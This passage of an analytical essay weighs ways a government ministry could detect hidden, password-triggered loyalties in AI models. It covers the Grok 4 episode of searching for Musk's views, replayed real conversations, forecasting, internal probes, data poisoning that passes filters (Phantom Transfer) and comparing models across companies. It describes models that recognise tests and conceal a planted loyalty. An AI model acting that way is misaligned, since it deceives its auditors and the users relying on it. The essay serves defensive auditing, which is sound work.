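Surprise audits also work less well on models than on managers. A manager who has falsified the accounts needs time to hide the evidence before auditors arrive, but a model with a hidden loyalty can hide it without advance notice if it can recognise a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

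Current automated audits are often easy to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which 95% of transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor, were judged less realistic than matching transcripts from real use. The paper's method narrows this gap by using more computation to criticise and revise the auditor's messages, and by running the model inside the same software that real users have, so that the model's instructions and tools look the same. The ministry's auditors would need to copy the ministry's system, which they can do only if they know how its staff use the model.

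### Situations from real use

Auditors can also examine situations that arise in real use. The best-known case of a deployed model favouring one person's views came to light through real use in July 2025, without the involvement of professional auditors.

Shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users on X noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". In a case quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, the reasoning included an explicit statement that Grok was considering alignment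 with Musk's view.

The result was not consistent. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, despite the one-word limit.

Willison also asked Grok for its standing instructions, which did not mention Musk. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. The company also added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

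Musk would be on any list of principals for an xAI model. But an auditor reasoning from his interests would probably have tested questions about electric cars or rocket contracts, and might never have tried changing "one" to "you" in a question. Users found the behaviour within days because many of them ask a new chatbot for its opinions, and because they could see its searches. They would have had much less to notice if the model had concealed its loyalty, or acted on it only when gas contracts came up.

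A developer can also use real conversations to audit a model before release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Before GPT-5.1's release, this method would have revealed a new way the model exploited flaws in how training rewards answers.

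The replayed conversations also predicted whether known kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They got the direction right 84% of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older test set consists of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, and it covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, it was a poor guide to how the next model would change, getting the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations.

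Estimates of the actual rates were less reliable. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show the new misbehaviour 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real one, particularly in the tools the model could use. With a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

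The ministry could not rely on these results, because the main experiments left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Outside auditors have even less data. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the results were informative but weaker. People who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and the conversations are now a few years old.

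The ministry could, however, run the new model on five years of its own briefings and tenders, including decisions that no threat model covers, such as the choice of a pipeline route that would enrich a landowner.

Rare decisions remain a problem even with good records. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about three in 100,000 conversations, and OpenAI recommends targeted tests for risks that are rare but severe. Developers can base such tests on real failures, but only after somebody notices the first one. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI wrote tests based on what had gone wrong and found that improving the model on them made it safer in use.

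### Why forecasts miss a planted trigger

Forecasting does not reliably solve this problem. Jones and colleagues can project from the worst test queries to failures too rare to appear in a test, but a planted trigger can make that projection fail.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 ordinary queries, the worst has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disloyal answer, and the tenth worst has a one-in-10-million chance. Extending a line through these two points, on the scale Jones and colleagues use, gives a chance of about one in 26,000 for the worst of 100,000 queries. But if one of those 100,000 contains the password for a loyalty that activates 70% of the time, that query's true chance is 70%, and an auditor would see no sign of this in the ordinary queries.

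The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and an attacker who plants a trigger tries to make them differ. Forecasts could work better for a loyalty that strengthens gradually as situations approach its activation condition, because mild cases would then give some warning of severe ones.

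### Signs of loyalty when the model is not acting

Auditors would not need to create the right situation if they could detect a loyalty while the model was behaving well. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon argues that this may be possible for judgment-based loyalties. A model with such a loyalty has to consider, perhaps on every input, whether it could help its principal and whether it would get caught. That reasoning may leave traces even when the model decides not to act.

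Kwon suggests that auditors could check whether the model gave a meaningful probability to a disloyal action it didn't choose, and search its internal activity for signs that it was weighing whether to act. If the model writes out its reasoning, they could also look for remarks that an action would help the principal but is too risky.

The argument is plausible for a model that deliberates, but weaker for a loyalty that works like a reflex, which may be all that Lamerton and Roger's models learned. Kwon also accepts that a password-triggered model may show these traces only when the password is present.

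One early tool for finding internal signs of loyalty is 2vane's *LoyalLens*, which came out of a research sprint. Its developer trained pairs of small models on the same data, except that about 120 tokens in the answers favoured a fictional principal in one version and were neutral in the other. The developer then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the loyal model from the neutral one by their internal activity.

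It scored a perfect 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The developer contrasts this with the 0% detection rate of Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors when they didn't know the principal. But those auditors had to describe an unknown loyalty in full, with no twin for comparison, so the two figures measure very different things.

The developer anticipates the objection that any two separately trained models might be distinguishable, and replies that this pair differs only in the loyalty. That makes it a good experiment, but a real auditor has one suspect model and no otherwise identical model to compare it with. Comparing the suspect with an earlier version would also reveal thousands of changes unrelated to the loyalty. The signal did not carry over from one principal to another either, so auditors would still need to guess whom the model serves.

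The results do not test Kwon's argument either. LoyalLens separately measures how much a model favours its principal in general and how much more it does so when the principal has more at stake. The test models favoured their principals in general but did not treat the principals' interests as a reason to act, so there may have been no hidden deliberation to find.

### Records of the training data

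A developer could instead look for the loyalty in the training data, before the model learns it. Lamerton and Roger's data monitor found some of their loyalty examples without knowing the target, but it depended on those examples looking harmful.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show that harmful training examples can look innocent. They instructed one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to prefer it.

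In the main comparison, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean data at similar rates. One filter was an AI judge that was given the target, the method and the name of the model that had written the answers. After training on the data, GPT-4.1 was asked 50 questions about its favourites, and the table gives the share of answers that named the target.

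| Target | After removing a random 10% of the data | After filtering by the fully informed judge | After paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing weakened the preference but did not eliminate it in any of the four cases. The judge's failure is more striking, because knowing exactly who the beneficiary was barely helped someone reading the training data.

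Auditors who questioned the finished models did better. Direct questioning turned up signs of a problem in every evaluation of the models with a simple preference, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. It was much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger, and Petri hardly distinguished any of the poisoned models from the clean one.

This is strong evidence against relying on filters, but weaker evidence about hidden loyalties. As Kwon points out, naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country is very different from working out how to advance its interests without getting caught. Draganov and colleagues also tested only data with short answers, and did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison.

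Investigators could use records of the training data to exploit a weakness in their attack. The attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples, and in most of the experiments every example was poisoned. An attacker using this method would probably need to supply a large part of a training dataset. If the developer records where each batch came from and who changed it, investigators can look into a suspicious source without knowing whom the data favours. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model. But an insider might be able to falsify the records, and the ministry can't inspect them unless the developer agrees.

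### Comparing models from different companies

Dave Banerjee's proposal to have models from different companies check one another's work would be easier for the ministry to adopt. It could have models from three companies score the bids for each important tender. If a reference number in a bid's footer makes one model favour the bidder, the other two should score the bid normally. The ministry would see the disagreement before it signed the contract, without having to guess the password.

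Honest models also disagree, especially about close decisions, where a loyal model's small bias can most easily change the outcome. If the models disagree on 20 of 100 close tenders in an ordinary year, one more disagreement would not prove that a model has a hidden loyalty. But people could review all 21 before awarding the contracts, which would limit the harm even if nobody identified the loyalty.

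The comparison fails if the models share the loyalty. If each of the three has an independent 10% chance of being loyal to the exporting state, the probability that at least two are loyal is 2.8%. If all three would get the loyalty from the same source, that probability is 10%, because if one is loyal, all three would be, and they would agree on the wrong answer.

A state with insiders at several companies could create that situation, and so might shared training data. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, answers written by a Google model passed on a preference for Reagan to models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Alibaba's model named Reagan in 96% of answers after training on the Reagan data, but Catholicism in only 12% after training on the Catholicism data. Companies that train on the same public dataset could acquire the same preference without an insider at any of them.

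Banerjee also worries that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which he thinks is more likely than not. Weaker models might then miss a subtle vulnerability in the leader's code, or be unable to do the task at all.

### What auditors still have to foresee

None of these methods needs a complete list of targets, but all of them depend on someone knowing something in advance.

| Method | What someone still has to know | Chance of catching a password-triggered loyalty |
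|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable tests | What a disloyal answer looks like, and how to make a test realistic | Almost none |
| Replayed real use | Which past work resembles future decisions | Poor, unless the password is already in the records |
| Signs inside the model | So far, the principal | Poor without the password |
| Training-data records | What a suspicious source or change looks like | Possible |
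| Comparison across companies | Which decisions are worth checking | Good, if the other models don't share the loyalty |

If each of the five methods independently caught 15% of the loyalties missing from the list, together they would catch 56% of them. If the list covered 60% of loyalties, that would add 22 percentage points to the ministry's chance of detecting one. But the methods are not independent. A password defeats all of the first three, and the fourth requires the developer's cooperation.

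A ministry that suspects a password trigger therefore has to rely mostly on comparing models during real decisions. It can't do that for every letter, so it has to choose which decisions to check. Choosing decisions is much easier than guessing a trigger, because the ministry knows when it will award its next pipeline contract and roughly how much the contract is worth.
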